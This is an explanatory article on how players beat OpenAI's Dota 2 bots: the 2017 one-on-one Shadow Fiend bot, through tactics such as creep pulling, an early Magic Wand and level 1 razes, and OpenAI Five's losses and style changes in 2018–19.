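# How players beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots in 2017 and 2019

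## What were the two bots, and what game were they playing?

Between 2017 and 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, trained two programs to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. The first program played a reduced, one-on-one version of the game, and in August 2017 it beat several of the best professionals in the world. The second, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI also let the public play against each program, and some of them won.

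### The game

Valve, an American games company, released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams have bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a large structure inside the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, which has its own spells. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019), OpenAI's paper on its second program, gives the number of available heroes as 117 and the length of a game as about 45 minutes.

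Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases. At fixed intervals, each side sends a wave of creeps down every lane. Creeps are weak, computer-controlled soldiers that walk towards the enemy base and attack any enemy units or buildings they meet. The two sides' waves usually collide somewhere along the lane and fight. If one wave wins, it walks on until it reaches a tower.

Towers are defensive buildings that shoot at enemies within range. Each side has three in every lane, with tier 1 furthest from the base, tier 2 behind it and tier 3 at the base. A last pair, tier 4, guards the Ancient. Attackers have to take a lane's towers in order, and they normally attack a tower alongside a creep wave because the creeps draw its fire away from heroes. Creeps also damage towers, so an undefended tower can fall with no enemy hero nearby.

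Heroes start weak and get stronger by killing creeps and enemy heroes, which gives them experience and gold. Experience raises a hero's level and strengthens its spells, and gold buys items. Only the hero that lands the final blow on a creep (the "last hit") gets its gold. Items can add speed or health, heal the hero once, or give it a new ability, and a hero can have six in use at a time. Each side has a courier, a unit that cannot fight but carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. The jungle between the lanes has neutral monsters that also give gold and experience. An early lead tends to grow, because the richer hero wins the next fight more easily.

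Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings, so an enemy hero who leaves a lane could be going almost anywhere. Players can see more of the map by placing wards, small items that reveal the ground around them. But much of good play is still guessing where the missing enemies are and deciding how many defenders to send.

A hero that dies returns at its own base after a wait. Later in the game, the wait grows long enough for the other team to destroy several buildings. A player with enough gold can pay for a buyback, which revives the hero immediately, but must then wait before buying back again. Losing a fight is therefore much worse when the players whose heroes died don't have enough gold to buy back.

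Before play starts, the two teams choose their heroes in a phase called the draft. Some combinations of heroes are good at five-against-five fights, others at destroying buildings quickly or surviving until they are rich. Teams also choose heroes to counter the other side's earlier picks, and a team can lose to equally skilled players because of a bad draft.

Dota 2 measures a player's skill with a matchmaking rating, or MMR. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a post on the first bot, reported that 15% of players were below 1,500, 58% below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500. The professionals the bot played that year had ratings between 7,300 and 10,000.

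The one-on-one version keeps the creeps, towers, gold and items but gives each side a single hero, and the two meet in one lane. It also ends much sooner. According to Peng's report for the technology outlet Synced, *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018), the winner is the first player to kill the opponent twice or to destroy one enemy tower. One death therefore puts a player halfway to losing, and losing a tower ends the game even if creeps did all the damage. The tricks that players found in 2017 all aimed at one of these two conditions.

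### Policies and self-play

Both bots learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. This training produces a policy, which Berner and colleagues define as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. At each step, the neural network takes in the current state of the game and what it has retained from earlier steps, then assigns a probability to each available action. The system draws one action from that distribution.

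According to OpenAI (2018), the post that announced OpenAI Five, neither Dota bot tried out moves and replies before acting, the way a chess program typically does. When a player did something odd, the bot could not work through the consequences on the spot, so its response depended on what its network had learned in training.

That training was self-play, in which the policy played only against current and past copies of itself, and OpenAI's software adjusted it towards whatever had earned more reward. The policy began with random parameters. OpenAI reported that in Five's first games the heroes wandered the map aimlessly, and that recognisable human habits, such as collecting gold in a lane, appeared after some hours. Neither bot was trained on recordings of human games, though Five's training did make small use of human data, in the form of statistics on which items people usually buy.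 OpenAI also varied the conditions of the training games at random.

### The one-on-one bot of August 2017

The first bot played Shadow Fiend, a hero whose main weapon is the raze, a short-range damage spell. It received data about the heroes, creeps, courier and terrain near its hero through the programming interface that Valve provides for bots, rather than by looking at a screen. OpenAI intended this data to match what a human player can see, so the fog applied to the bot as well. The bot could move, attack or use an item. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the short post that announced the bot, described its actions per minute as comparable to an average human player's. But it reacted faster than a person. OpenAI later gave its reaction time as 67 milliseconds, while a person typically needs about 250 to respond to something they see.

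The bot's play came from more than one training process. OpenAI's staff drew up a few dozen item builds (plans of what to buy) that the bot could use in training, then picked one for its matches. They also separately trained the opening move, the creep block, in which a hero walks in front of its own first wave of creeps to slow it down, so that the two sides' waves meet nearer to its own tower. OpenAI trained this separately because the block happens before the opponent comes into view.

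The bot was very good in ordinary play. On an empty lane, it was on course for about 97 last hits in ten minutes, out of a theoretical maximum of 101. This figure is extrapolated because the bot destroyed the tower before the ten minutes were up. The games followed standard tournament rules, which were not simplified for the bot, so special rules don't explain the players' wins.

### OpenAI Five

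OpenAI Five was five copies of one network with about 159 million parameters, one copy for each hero on the team. The copies could not send each other messages, but they received nearly the same input because teammates in Dota 2 share their vision. Each copy received around 16,000 values per step through the game's interface, including the position, health and recent damage of up to 189 units. When an enemy hero went into the fog, the input repeated what the team had last seen of it.

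The game runs at 30 frames per second and Five acted on every fourth frame, up to seven and a half times a second or roughly 20,000 steps in a full game. The version of June 2018 made 150 to 170 actions a minute and reacted in 80 milliseconds on average. By 2019 OpenAI had slowed its reactions to an average of 217 milliseconds, according to Berner and colleagues, with a range of 167 to 267 depending on when in its four-frame cycle something happened. That is close to human reaction times measured in the laboratory, though Berner and colleagues think people react more slowly in the middle of a Dota game. Five had another advantage throughout, because it received all the visible information at once, while a human has to click around the map and the menus to collect it.

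Several decisions never reached the network. Hand-written rules settled

- the order in which each hero improved its spells,
- which items it bought and when,
- which items it kept ready for use and which it left in its backpack, and
- what the courier did.

These scripts mostly dated from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions and OpenAI handed over others one by one. Buyback moved from script to network in December 2018. According to the paper, the rest stayed scripted because Five had already reached superhuman play without the change. Because its purchases were scripted, Five bought the same items for a given hero in every match, whatever its opponents did, while a human team could change its purchases to suit the game.

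The network was also not trained to draft heroes, since its training games used random line-ups. For matches, OpenAI's team computed the network's estimate of its chance of winning at the start of a game for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two five-hero teams. A separate program then picked, at each turn, the hero that left Five best off if the opponents chose their best replies. The quality of the drafts therefore depended on those estimates, which came from games the bot had played against itself.

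Five played with two restrictions in April 2019. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the human side drafted from the same 17. The game also left out Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon, which let a player control several units at once. OpenAI removed them to avoid the engineering work of teaching the bot to handle extra units. This took away one of the usual ways for the human teams to attack a lane without risking a hero.

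Peng gives the number of heroes as 18, which was right for August 2018. The team later dropped one, Lich, because a new version of Dota 2 had changed his abilities (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI had also trained the bot with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, but it reached only about 5,000 MMR on the new ones, far above most players but below professional level. Earlier versions of Five had more restrictions. In June 2018, for instance, the game was played without wards or Roshan, the strongest of the neutral monsters.

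### Timeline

The project was public for less than three years. OpenAI kept changing both bots, sometimes from one day to the next, so a result against "the bot" applies to the version in use on that date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2017 | First result with reinforcement learning, in a simple test: one hero learns to attack another while staying out of its reach |
| Early June 2017 | The one-on-one bot beats a tester rated 1,500 MMR |
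| 8 July 2017 | It narrowly wins its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500 |
| 7–10 August 2017 | It beats a series of professionals, including Arteezy (10–0) and Sumail (6–0), and loses one game to Pajkatt |
| 11 August 2017 | It beats Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage at The International, the game's yearly championship |
| August 2017 | Visitors at The International play more than 1,000 games against it and find several ways to win |
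| 25 June 2018 | OpenAI announces OpenAI Five |
| 30 June 2018 | The training run that leads to the 2019 version begins |
| 5 August 2018 | Five wins two games out of three against a team of commentators and former professionals |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Five loses both its games at The International |
| October 2018 – February 2019 | Five wins ten private games out of ten against three strong teams |
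| 13 April 2019 | Five beats OG 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI opens Five to the public in an online event, the Arena |
| 22 April 2019 | OpenAI ends the training run |
| 13 December 2019 | OpenAI publishes its paper on Five |

The last date comes from OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019).

### Exploits and plain skill

An exploit is a strategy that uses a specific gap in the bot to win more than the player's general skill would explain. A player who aims better, collects more gold and judges fights more accurately wins the same way the bot usually does, which shows only that the bot is not the strongest player around. A player using an exploit may be clearly weaker than people the bot has just beaten. Others can copy the method once they hear of it, and the same moves would often fail against a competent human, who would notice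 and respond.

The one-on-one bot seems to have lost both to normal play and to unconventional tactics. Kollortz (2019), in *Open AI Five*, a set of university seminar slides, records that on 7 September 2017 a professional became the first to beat it "with normal gameplay". The slides are a secondary source, so the exact date may be unreliable, but they are right to specify normal gameplay, because players had already beaten the bot by other means some weeks earlier, during The International in August.

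It is sometimes hard to tell whether players exploited a bot's weakness or played well. In 2017 OpenAI listed three kinds of "successful exploits" and said that one of them "requires a lot of skill". In the same post, it argued that in the five-a-side game such weaknesses "aren't exploits at all", because a full game of Dota 2 is so varied that coping with strange situations is part of playing it. This argument has some merit. A team that refuses to fight and attacks buildings on the other side of the map is using an old human strategy, and if it beats a bot, the cause could be a weakness in the bot or good play by the team.

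One game isn't enough to tell which it was. Repeated wins are better evidence, especially when the same team or the same plan keeps beating a bot that almost nobody else can beat. For its 2019 public event, OpenAI asked how far Five is "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten", which allowed for both answers.

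## How did players beat the one-on-one bot in 2017?

During the week of The International, six current and former professionals played 30 games against the one-on-one bot and won three. Visitors to the tournament then played more than 1,000 games against it, with prizes for winning, and dozens of visitors beat it. The professionals had played as they normally would, but most of the winning visitors used tactics that few people would try against a human.

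### The professionals' games

OpenAI's team set the bot up in a locker room under Seattle's KeyArena, and Valve brought in professionals who were in town for the tournament. Two of the developers, Greg Brockman and Szymon Sidor, described the week in Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). Brockman said the team had put its chances at about 50/50 before the first game, but the results OpenAI published on 16 August were much better.

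| Date | Player | MMR | Games the bot won | Games the player won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 8,900 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, against the newest version | 8,300 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, against the version of 9 August | 8,300 | 1 | 2 |
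| 11 August | Dendi, on stage | 7,300 | 2 | 0 |

Three months later, Brockman and Sidor remembered some of these scores differently (five wins over Sumail, ten or eleven over Arteezy). OpenAI wrote its list within days of the games, so the list is more reliable.

In its first announcement, on the day of the Dendi match, OpenAI called the bot "undefeated against many top professionals" and named Sumail and Arteezy. The newest version had not lost to either player. But Pajkatt had beaten the bot four days earlier, and Sumail had won two games against the previous day's version. Readers learned of these losses only from OpenAI's second post.

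Dendi's match gives an idea of how the bot usually won. According to MCV's *OpenAI Dota 2 bot beats Dendi in showmatch at The International*, the bot starved him of creeps and then reached level three before him. Shadow Fiend's attacks get stronger as he kills creeps, so a player who loses the first few minutes also hits more weakly in the next few. Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* describes two of the bot's other habits, zoning and raze faking. When zoning, it kept the enemy hero too far from the creeps to earn anything from them. When raze faking, it began the movement of casting a raze and then stopped, so that the opponent dodged unnecessarily.

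In a tweet reprinted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Bot Beats Pro Gamers*, Dendi wrote that he was sure it was possible to beat the bot, but that he would need many more tries. He thought the first few levels mattered most. Visitors to the tournament then played the bot, and two of their three main methods for beating it involved attacking it at level 1.

### Pajkatt's magic wand

Pajkatt lost his first two games and won the third by buying a Magic Wand earlier than the bot had ever seen anyone buy one. The wand gains a charge whenever a nearby enemy hero casts a spell that its owner can see, and the owner can spend all the charges at once to restore health and mana (the energy used to cast spells). Both players were using Shadow Fiend and cast its raze spells often, so the bot charged Pajkatt's wand by attacking him.

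The video OpenAI published with its post shows Pajkatt baiting the bot into a fight, then healing mid-fight with the wand and Faerie Fires, cheap items that restore a little health immediately. The wand disrupted the bot's ability to calculate who would win a fight, which Brockman said was very good.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bot has 300 health, Pajkatt has 250, and each does 50 damage a second to the other. Without healing, Pajkatt dies after five seconds and the bot survives with 50 health, so the bot is right to attack. But if Pajkatt's wand can instantly restore 150 health, he effectively has 400. Attacking is then a mistake, because the bot dies after six seconds and Pajkatt survives with 100 health.

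Sidor said Pajkatt had built up more wand charges than the bot had ever seen in a game. The bot hadn't seen that many because none of the item builds on OpenAI's training list included an early wand, which Sidor called a small bug in the set-up. Brockman thought Pajkatt had worked out that the wand might be a blind spot and had tested it on purpose. Brockman was guessing, but his explanation would fit the way Pajkatt played the fight.

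OpenAI responded by adding the early wand to the list of builds that could come up in training games, so the bot would sometimes play against a wand and sometimes carry one itself. The developers left the bot to learn from these games how to treat wands, rather than writing a rule for it.

Doing this overnight was hard. OpenAI normally trained a bot from random parameters for about two weeks, but more professionals were due within days, so the team altered the run that was already going. Any mistake would have ruined it, and there was no time to start again. Two people read through every change because nobody trusted a single tired reviewer. The altered run started at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, a little over a day before Arteezy's games.

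The fix seems to have worked, although the evidence is indirect. No later professional is on record as winning with an early wand, but OpenAI didn't report that anyone tried it again. Sumail provided more telling evidence when he noticed that the bot had learned to cast razes from places where its opponent couldn't see it. OpenAI's developers then discovered that a spell cast out of the enemy's sight adds no charge to the enemy's wand. A bot that had practised against wands would have had a good reason to pick up this habit.

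### The bot that looked broken

At about one o'clock on Wednesday, three hours before Arteezy was due, OpenAI's semi-professional tester tried the latest version from the altered run. He reported that it was completely broken, because it took a lot of damage from the first wave of creeps for no apparent reason. He ran in to kill it to show how easy this was to punish, but he lost five times in a row before he worked out how to beat it.

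According to OpenAI, the bot had learned to bait opponents by letting itself look weak, waiting for them to attack, and then fighting back at full strength. This worked in training against other copies of the bot, which had become eager to attack a wounded enemy. Against a strong player who stayed calm, the bot lost health for nothing. Sidor said the right response was to wait, since the bot had already put itself at a disadvantage, but that people found it hard to resist going for the kill.

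To work around this, one developer joined two bots together, so that Monday's version played the first wave and the new version played the rest. He finished 20 minutes before the games were due to start. Arteezy lost to this combination three times, according to Brockman. Sidor stood beside the player as the switch approached, ready to distract him if the bot did something silly. Meanwhile, the rest of the team left the new version training. After three more hours, it had met enough opponents who didn't fall for the bait that it stopped baiting. Arteezy played this version too and lost.

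The tester's winning method worked for only an afternoon before self-play removed it without human help. But more training alone would not have brought an early wand into the games until a person added it to the list.

### Sumail's two wins

All three of Monday's players said Sumail would work out how to beat the bot, and Arteezy said Sumail could. Sumail then lost all six games against the 10 August version and called it unbeatable, but he later beat the previous day's version two games to one.

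The two versions were fairly close in skill. OpenAI tracked the bot's progress with TrueSkill, a rating similar to chess's Elo, which it calculated from games between versions of the bot. An update to the creep block after Arteezy's games raised the bot's rating by one point, and further training before Sumail's match raised it by two more.

Nine games are too few to show how much this mattered to Sumail. If the two versions had been equally hard for him, the chance of both his wins coming in the three games against the older one would be 1 in 12 (3 of the 36 ways to place two wins among nine games), which is suggestive but not strong evidence. He also seems to have played the older version second, so six games of practice against a very similar opponent may have helped him. Still, his two wins are the best sign from that week that a top player could beat a slightly weaker version of the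 bot in more or less ordinary play. OpenAI didn't say how he won them.

Sources disagree about which version of the bot Dendi played on stage the next day. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion under standard tournament rules* credits the 10 August version with beating both him and Sumail. OpenAI reports that the 11 August bot won 60% of its games against the previous day's version, which implies that Dendi played a newer one. OpenAI is more likely to be right. The 60% win rate also shows that one day's training brought only a small improvement by then.

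### More than 1,000 games by any means

After the Dendi match, anyone at the tournament could play the bot, which Sidor recalls OpenAI setting up on about 50 computers. The first 50 people to win would each get an Arcana, a costume for Shadow Fiend. htxt (2017), a South African technology site, quotes a tweet by the journalist Victoria Rose saying that all 50 Arcanas were gone by the end of the night. Dot Esports reports the same and adds that non-professional players had worked out the bot's weaknesses.

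The non-professionals who beat the bot were not a random sample of players, since they had travelled to a Dota 2 championship and queued to play it. OpenAI mentions that several of them had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, which made them about as good as Blitz, who had lost to the bot 3–0 on the Monday.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the wins. If each prize stands for one win, players won at least 50 of the 1,000 or more games, or roughly 5%. They may have won more after the prizes ran out. htxt reports that visitors took time to find the flaws, so they probably had a better chance of winning later in the evening.

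Even a 5% win rate doesn't mean that the visitors did better against the bot than Arteezy did. A player with a 5% chance in each game loses ten in a row about 60% of the time. With so many attempts, some unlikely wins were bound to happen, and once somebody had found a good method, other people could copy it. The professionals also had a different goal. When the interviewer asked whether they had started discussing counter-intuitive ways to beat the bot, Sidor said he didn't think they were interested, because they mostly wanted an opponent that would improve their play.

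OpenAI had expected the public to find ways to beat the bot. Sidor said the team assumed exploits existed, since the bot could learn only from what its training games contained. OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three groups.

### Creep pulling

This was the strangest of the three, and it involved hardly any fighting. It made use of the rule that a player wins by destroying one tower. The steps were as follows:

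1. The player leaves the middle of the lane and walks around the bot's outer towers, to the stretch between its tier 2 and tier 3 towers where its creeps first appear.
2. As a new wave appears, the player gets its attention. The creeps chase the player's hero instead of marching down the lane.
3. The player keeps moving, stays ahead of the creeps, and returns in time to collect the next wave in the same way.
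4. The player's own creeps march down the lane as usual. They meet no enemy wave, so they walk on to the bot's tower and attack it.
5. After enough waves, the tower falls and the player wins.

OpenAI wrote that players ended up with dozens of creeps chasing them around the map. Early in a standard game, a wave of four creeps sets out every 30 seconds, so a player who has collected every wave has 24 creeps in pursuit two and a half minutes after the first wave leaves. That many would kill a low-level hero very quickly if they caught up, so the player still had to move well, but running in a loop is much easier than beating the bot in a fight.

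At the other end of the lane, the bot had no creeps of its own to hold up the enemy's, so it had to stop every wave alone. It was good at killing creeps and could presumably destroy most of each wave, but some hit the tower a few times first. The damage added up, and OpenAI says the tower died "via attrition".

The missing creeps also took away the bot's easiest response, which was to ignore the player and race to destroy the first tower. It couldn't win that race without creeps at the player's tower to draw the tower's fire. The bot was probably getting richer, since it could collect gold from every enemy wave while the player earned almost nothing. That lead would have decided an ordinary game, but here the player never had to fight the stronger hero.

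A human opponent would notice within a wave or two that no friendly creeps were coming. They would go back, find a weak hero deep in their own territory with a crowd of creeps following it, and kill it with the help of the towers there. The bot didn't do this because nothing like it had come up in its games against itself.

Accounts from outside OpenAI fit this method fairly well. htxt quotes one of the prize winners, a Reddit user called menohaxor, as saying that the general strategy was "to win by claiming first tower". Creep pulling achieves this, whereas the other two groups of exploits aimed at kills. Farhan (2017), in *AI Bot Now Dominates 1v1 Dota 2*, wrote that several players found ways to confuse the bot and lure it away from its tower. In OpenAI's description, players lured the creeps instead. Farhan may have garbled the same trick, or some players may have led the bot itself away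 while their creeps attacked. It is hard to tell from one sentence, but both versions end with creeps at a badly defended tower.

Creep pulling is the clearest exploit of the three because it needs no special skill at fighting or last-hitting and would work poorly against most human players.

### Orb of Venom and Wind Lace

In the second method, the player went for kills, spending their starting gold on two cheap items. Wind Lace makes the hero run a little faster, and Orb of Venom adds poison to the hero's attacks, which slows the target and does some damage over the next few seconds. OpenAI says the pair gave the player a big advantage in movement speed at level 1 and allowed a quick "first blood", the first kill of the game.

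Speed matters so much because a hero has to stop to attack. When two heroes run equally fast, the one running away gains ground with every shot the other takes. A slightly faster pursuer regains some of that ground between shots.

Suppose, in round numbers, that two heroes run at 300 units a second and the attacker can hit from up to 500 units away. The attacker fires every 1.5 seconds and stands still for half a second to do it, so the fleeing hero gains 150 units with each shot. Starting from 100 units behind, the attacker can fire at distances of 100, 250 and 400 before the target is out of range. With both items, the attacker might run at 320 while the poison slows the target to 290. The target then gains 145 units during each shot but loses 30 in the second of running that follows, a net gain of 115. The attacker can now fire at 100, 215, 330 and 445, so the target takes four hits instead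 of three, plus the poison. Heroes have very little health at level 1, so one more hit is often enough to kill.

After the first kill, the player still had to kill the bot again, and by then it would be warier or at least a level or two stronger. The player had a lead from the gold and experience earned by the first kill and whatever the bot had missed while it was dead. The player had to use that lead before the bot's better last-hitting closed the gap. Buying these two items also meant going without others, such as healing items. If the first attack failed, the player was probably in a worse position than after a normal start.

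This method relied partly on an exploit and partly on skill. The shopping list is easy to copy, and the weakness was similar to the one Pajkatt had found, because the bot misjudged fights against unfamiliar items. A human can see what the other hero is carrying and stay near their own tower for the first few minutes, but the bot evidently didn't. The second kill, though, required playing well with a lead against an opponent that had just beaten some of the best players in the world. OpenAI doesn't report how often players got the first kill but not the second, which would be the most useful figure here.

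### Razes at level 1

The third group relied on raze, the hero's main spell. OpenAI says several players with ratings of 6,000 to 7,000 killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in a short time.

Shadow Fiend has three razes, which strike the ground at a short, a medium and a long distance in front of him. The player can't aim them with the mouse, so the hero must face the target and stand at the right distance to hit. The spell also has a visible wind-up, which gives the target time to step aside and is why raze faking works. Each raze takes several seconds to recharge, so three hits in quick succession require landing all three razes, and five require landing two more once they recharge. A level 1 hero has enough mana for only a few razes, so each miss wastes a large share of it.

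If razes did all the damage, OpenAI's numbers imply that each one took between a fifth and a third of the bot's health, so killing it took three to five razes. Players would also have mixed in some ordinary attacks. The hard part was landing the razes. A player who hits with 80% of their razes lands three in a row about half the time and five in a row about a third of the time. For a player who hits with half of them, the chances are 1 in 8 and 1 in 32. The bot reacted faster than a person, so the player had to aim where it was about to be, or catch it when it was committed to killing a creep.

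OpenAI singled out this method as needing skill, and it looks the least like an exploit. A player who lands razes better than the opponent can beat humans in the same way. The bot may also have had a weakness, because these players were weaker than the professionals it had just beaten repeatedly. It may have stood too close at the start of the game or underrated how much damage an opponent could do then. But these players also made many more attempts between them. If one attempt in twenty succeeded, an evening like this one would have produced several such kills even if the bot had no particular weakness.

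Attacking at level 1 made sense for a human in any case, because the bot's greatest strength was collecting gold and experience faster than its opponent, and at level 1 it hadn't yet collected any.

### The courier rush that failed

Some odd tactics didn't work. OpenAI's post includes a video of SirActionSlacks, a well-known entertainer in the Dota 2 community, trying to distract the bot with a "courier rush". Judging by the name, the idea was to send couriers at the bot so that it would chase them, or at least lose track of the hero. OpenAI says only that the strategy did not work.

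This failure shows that strangeness alone wasn't enough to beat the bot. The bot received data about couriers and would have encountered them in its training games, so it had some basis for judging how much attention they deserved. Creep pulling looked just as silly, but it also cut off the bot's creeps and brought down its tower.

### Could OpenAI have fixed these?

OpenAI wrote that fixing the three exploits in the one-on-one game would be similar to fixing the wand problem. Brockman told Y Combinator that much of the team's work during training was spotting an exploit and making a small change to remove it.

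This sounds right for Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, which are items that OpenAI could have added to the list of builds, as it had with the wand. Creep pulling is less straightforward because it is a way of moving around the map, so there was no list to add it to. The developers would have needed some way to make the training opponents walk behind the towers and keep collecting creeps for minutes, which is unrewarding until the tower falls. That may have been easy enough to arrange, but it is a different fix. More training might have been enough to produce better play at level 1 against accurate razes.

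OpenAI didn't report making any of these changes. By the time it published the list of exploits, the team had already turned to the five-a-side game.

### Wins in ordinary play

The bot continued to play professionals that autumn, and some of them streamed their games. By November at least one, who had played hundreds of games against the bot, was winning regularly. Brockman put this player's win rate at about 20%, and Sidor thought it might be 30%. Neither named the player. Sidor said the player had become "essentially as good as the bot" at the bot's own way of playing, rather than finding strategies to exploit it. Both developers found this surprising.

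Brockman said that professionals generally followed the same pattern. They could not beat the bot at all at first, but those who played it for long enough became quite good at it. The bot may not have been improving much by then, which would help explain their progress. Both figures are recollections. Brockman said he meant to analyse the statistics and write about them, and until somebody does, 20–30% is only a rough guide to how well the best human did.

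OpenAI's tester learned from the bot in this way, playing hundreds of games against it over the summer. In August, OpenAI had him play Arteezy to see how the two compared. Arteezy led for the whole game, so as a last resort the tester tried a strategy that the bot often used against him, and it worked. Brockman described the strategy as building up several waves of creeps, forcing the opponent away from the tower, healing, and then going in for the kill. Arteezy said afterwards that another professional, Paparazi, had once used it against him but that it wasn't common. A player who has learned habits like this one can beat the bot by playing the way it does, without having to confuse it.

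Kollortz dates the first such win to 7 September. This is unconfirmed, because the slide gives neither the player nor the score and no first-hand account mentions the game. The date is plausible, though, because it falls between the August event and the November interview, in which the developers mentioned a professional who was already winning by ordinary means.

Even if the date is right, the word "first" makes sense only if it means the first win against the version that had beaten Dendi, or a later version, by a player who used no unusual items or tricks. The same slide lists three earlier wins by professionals, one by Pajkatt on 7 August and two by Sumail on 10 August.

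## What weaknesses did OpenAI Five show before the public played it?

Before letting everyone play Five, OpenAI tested it in public at two events in August 2018 and in a match against OG in April 2019. The 2018 version usually won quickly or lost slowly, so a team that survived its first attacks had a good chance. Later versions could also win long games, but Five still had trouble with at least one common spell. OG never got far ahead, so the match didn't show how well Five could play from far behind.

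### The Benchmark of August 2018

In the first test, which OpenAI called the Benchmark, Five played Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander on 5 August. OpenAI (2018) put them in the top 0.05% of players and said that four had played professionally.

Five drafted its own heroes for the first two games. After the first draft, its network estimated a 95% chance of winning, although the human observers thought the line-ups were about even. Five won in under 22 minutes. After the second draft, the network estimated a 76.2% chance, and Five won in just under 25 minutes.

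PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that Five had 13 kills to the humans' four ten minutes into the first of these games. Fogged said that human teams often stop to consider whether they are strong enough to attack, while the bots seemed to know and attacked at once. Merlini said the bots attacked him under his own tower as the first creeps arrived, which human players seldom do.

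Before the match, MoonMeander had said that nobody could beat Five on precision, so the humans would have to use fog, items and spells in ways it didn't expect. Some of this worked in the second game. The humans' Earthshaker cast Fissure, which blocks the way with a long ridge of rock for several seconds, and cut off one of Five's heroes. The hero stood still until it died instead of trying to get out. The humans also escaped several fights by turning invisible, and Five often placed its wards in useless spots. But after 20 minutes, Five still had more than twice as many kills as the humans.

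For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose Five's heroes, and they deliberately picked a bad set. Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the start. The estimate peaked at 17% during the game, which Five lost after almost 36 minutes.

These estimates came from self-play, so 2.9% meant that Five would almost always lose with those heroes to an equally good opponent. The loss is therefore weak evidence that the humans had found a gap in Five's play. Fogged thought his team would have had about a 5% chance of winning if Five had drafted for itself.

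The game was still useful because it showed Five playing from behind. In *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a Reddit discussion of the match, the pseudonymous AI writer gwern noted that many viewers thought the bots had no coherent plan in the middle and end of the third game. One commentary he cited described many outright errors and even trouble moving units sensibly. gwern suspected that Five was built around the early game. It attacked early, put a low value on Shadow Fiend, and had estimated a 95% chance of winning before the first game began. He suggested that humans could endure the first rush to gain an advantage later.

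Another user asked whether attacking early might be the best way to play. It might have been, since a team that can win in 20 minutes doesn't need to play well at minute 45. But that would leave Five unprepared for a longer game against a team it couldn't beat in 20 minutes, and it met such a team within days.

### Team Secret and The International

On 9 August 2018 Five played three private games against Team Secret, a professional team. According to Berner and colleagues, Five won the first in 17 minutes, then lost the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. It drafted its own heroes in all three.

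The games at The International took place on 22 and 23 August, under different conditions. A third party chose the line-ups, and according to WIN.gg, an esports news site, a coin flip decided which team got which side of the map. The other big change, described in OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), was to the couriers. Until then, each hero had its own courier, which the enemy couldn't kill. These couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so Five's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to walk home to recover. At The International, each team had one courier, which the enemy could kill.

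Five's first opponent was paiN Gaming, which had already been knocked out of the 18-team tournament. The humans started well, Five recovered some ground in the middle of the game, and paiN won after more than 50 minutes. OpenAI attributed the loss to "various high-level strategic pushes by human players". The next day Five lost in about 45 minutes to a team of Chinese veterans playing as Big God. Their career winnings averaged about $1 million, and three of them had once been teammates. OpenAI said Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

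Both human teams won late in the game. One reason, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, is that gold matters more than kills. Killing a support, a hero who helps richer teammates and owns little, earns much less gold than killing one of those teammates. Destroying buildings also earns gold.

Five could win most of the small fights and still not get ahead if the other team collected creeps that Five left alone. Suppose, in round numbers, that killing a support earns 200 gold and killing a creep earns 40. A ten-kill lead is then worth 2,000 gold. Thirteen waves of four creeps are worth 2,080, and six waves set out every minute across the three lanes, so the other team can make up the difference with a little over two minutes' worth of creeps.

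A team that wants a long game avoids five-on-five fights while the opponent is stronger. It gives up the outer towers if necessary and sends heroes to collect gold wherever the opponent isn't. It starts taking fights once its richest heroes have bought their main items. By then, winning one fight can decide the game, and Five's early lead helps little unless Five has already used it to break into the other team's base.

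Five also seems to have wasted some of its chances. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* looked back on the two losses and described Five as very good in the lanes and in fights but poor at "ganking and farming". Ganking means ambushing an enemy hero, usually with help from another lane, and farming means collecting gold steadily. Press coverage of the paiN game also described an odd fixation with killing the monster Roshan, which gives a hero an extra life. Five sometimes left its own territory undefended to do it. PC Gamer adds that both human teams took time to trap Five's heroes in places they couldn't get out of. The teams did this partly for fun, but the trapped heroes showed the same kind of problem as the hero that stood still behind the Fissure.

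OpenAI didn't think the new courier rule had caused the losses, and the Team Secret games support this, since Five had lost them with the old couriers and with heroes it had drafted itself. It may still have been below its best at The International, because it had less than a week to train after OpenAI moved it to a new version of Dota 2 on 17 August and to the single courier at about the same time. OpenAI said Five needed more training, some bug fixes and the removal of its remaining scripts.

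### How Five's style changed

Berner and colleagues report that Five's playing style changed clearly during training. Early on, it put large group fights ahead of collecting gold for later, which left it far behind when the enemy avoided those fights. It often won in under 20 minutes if it got an early lead, but if it fell behind, it could not recover and lost, often after more than 45 minutes.

Later versions gave more of the team's gold to the strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still relied on group fights and pressed hard when they had a big lead. When they were behind, though, they avoided fights and collected gold, which Five did not usually do in August 2018.

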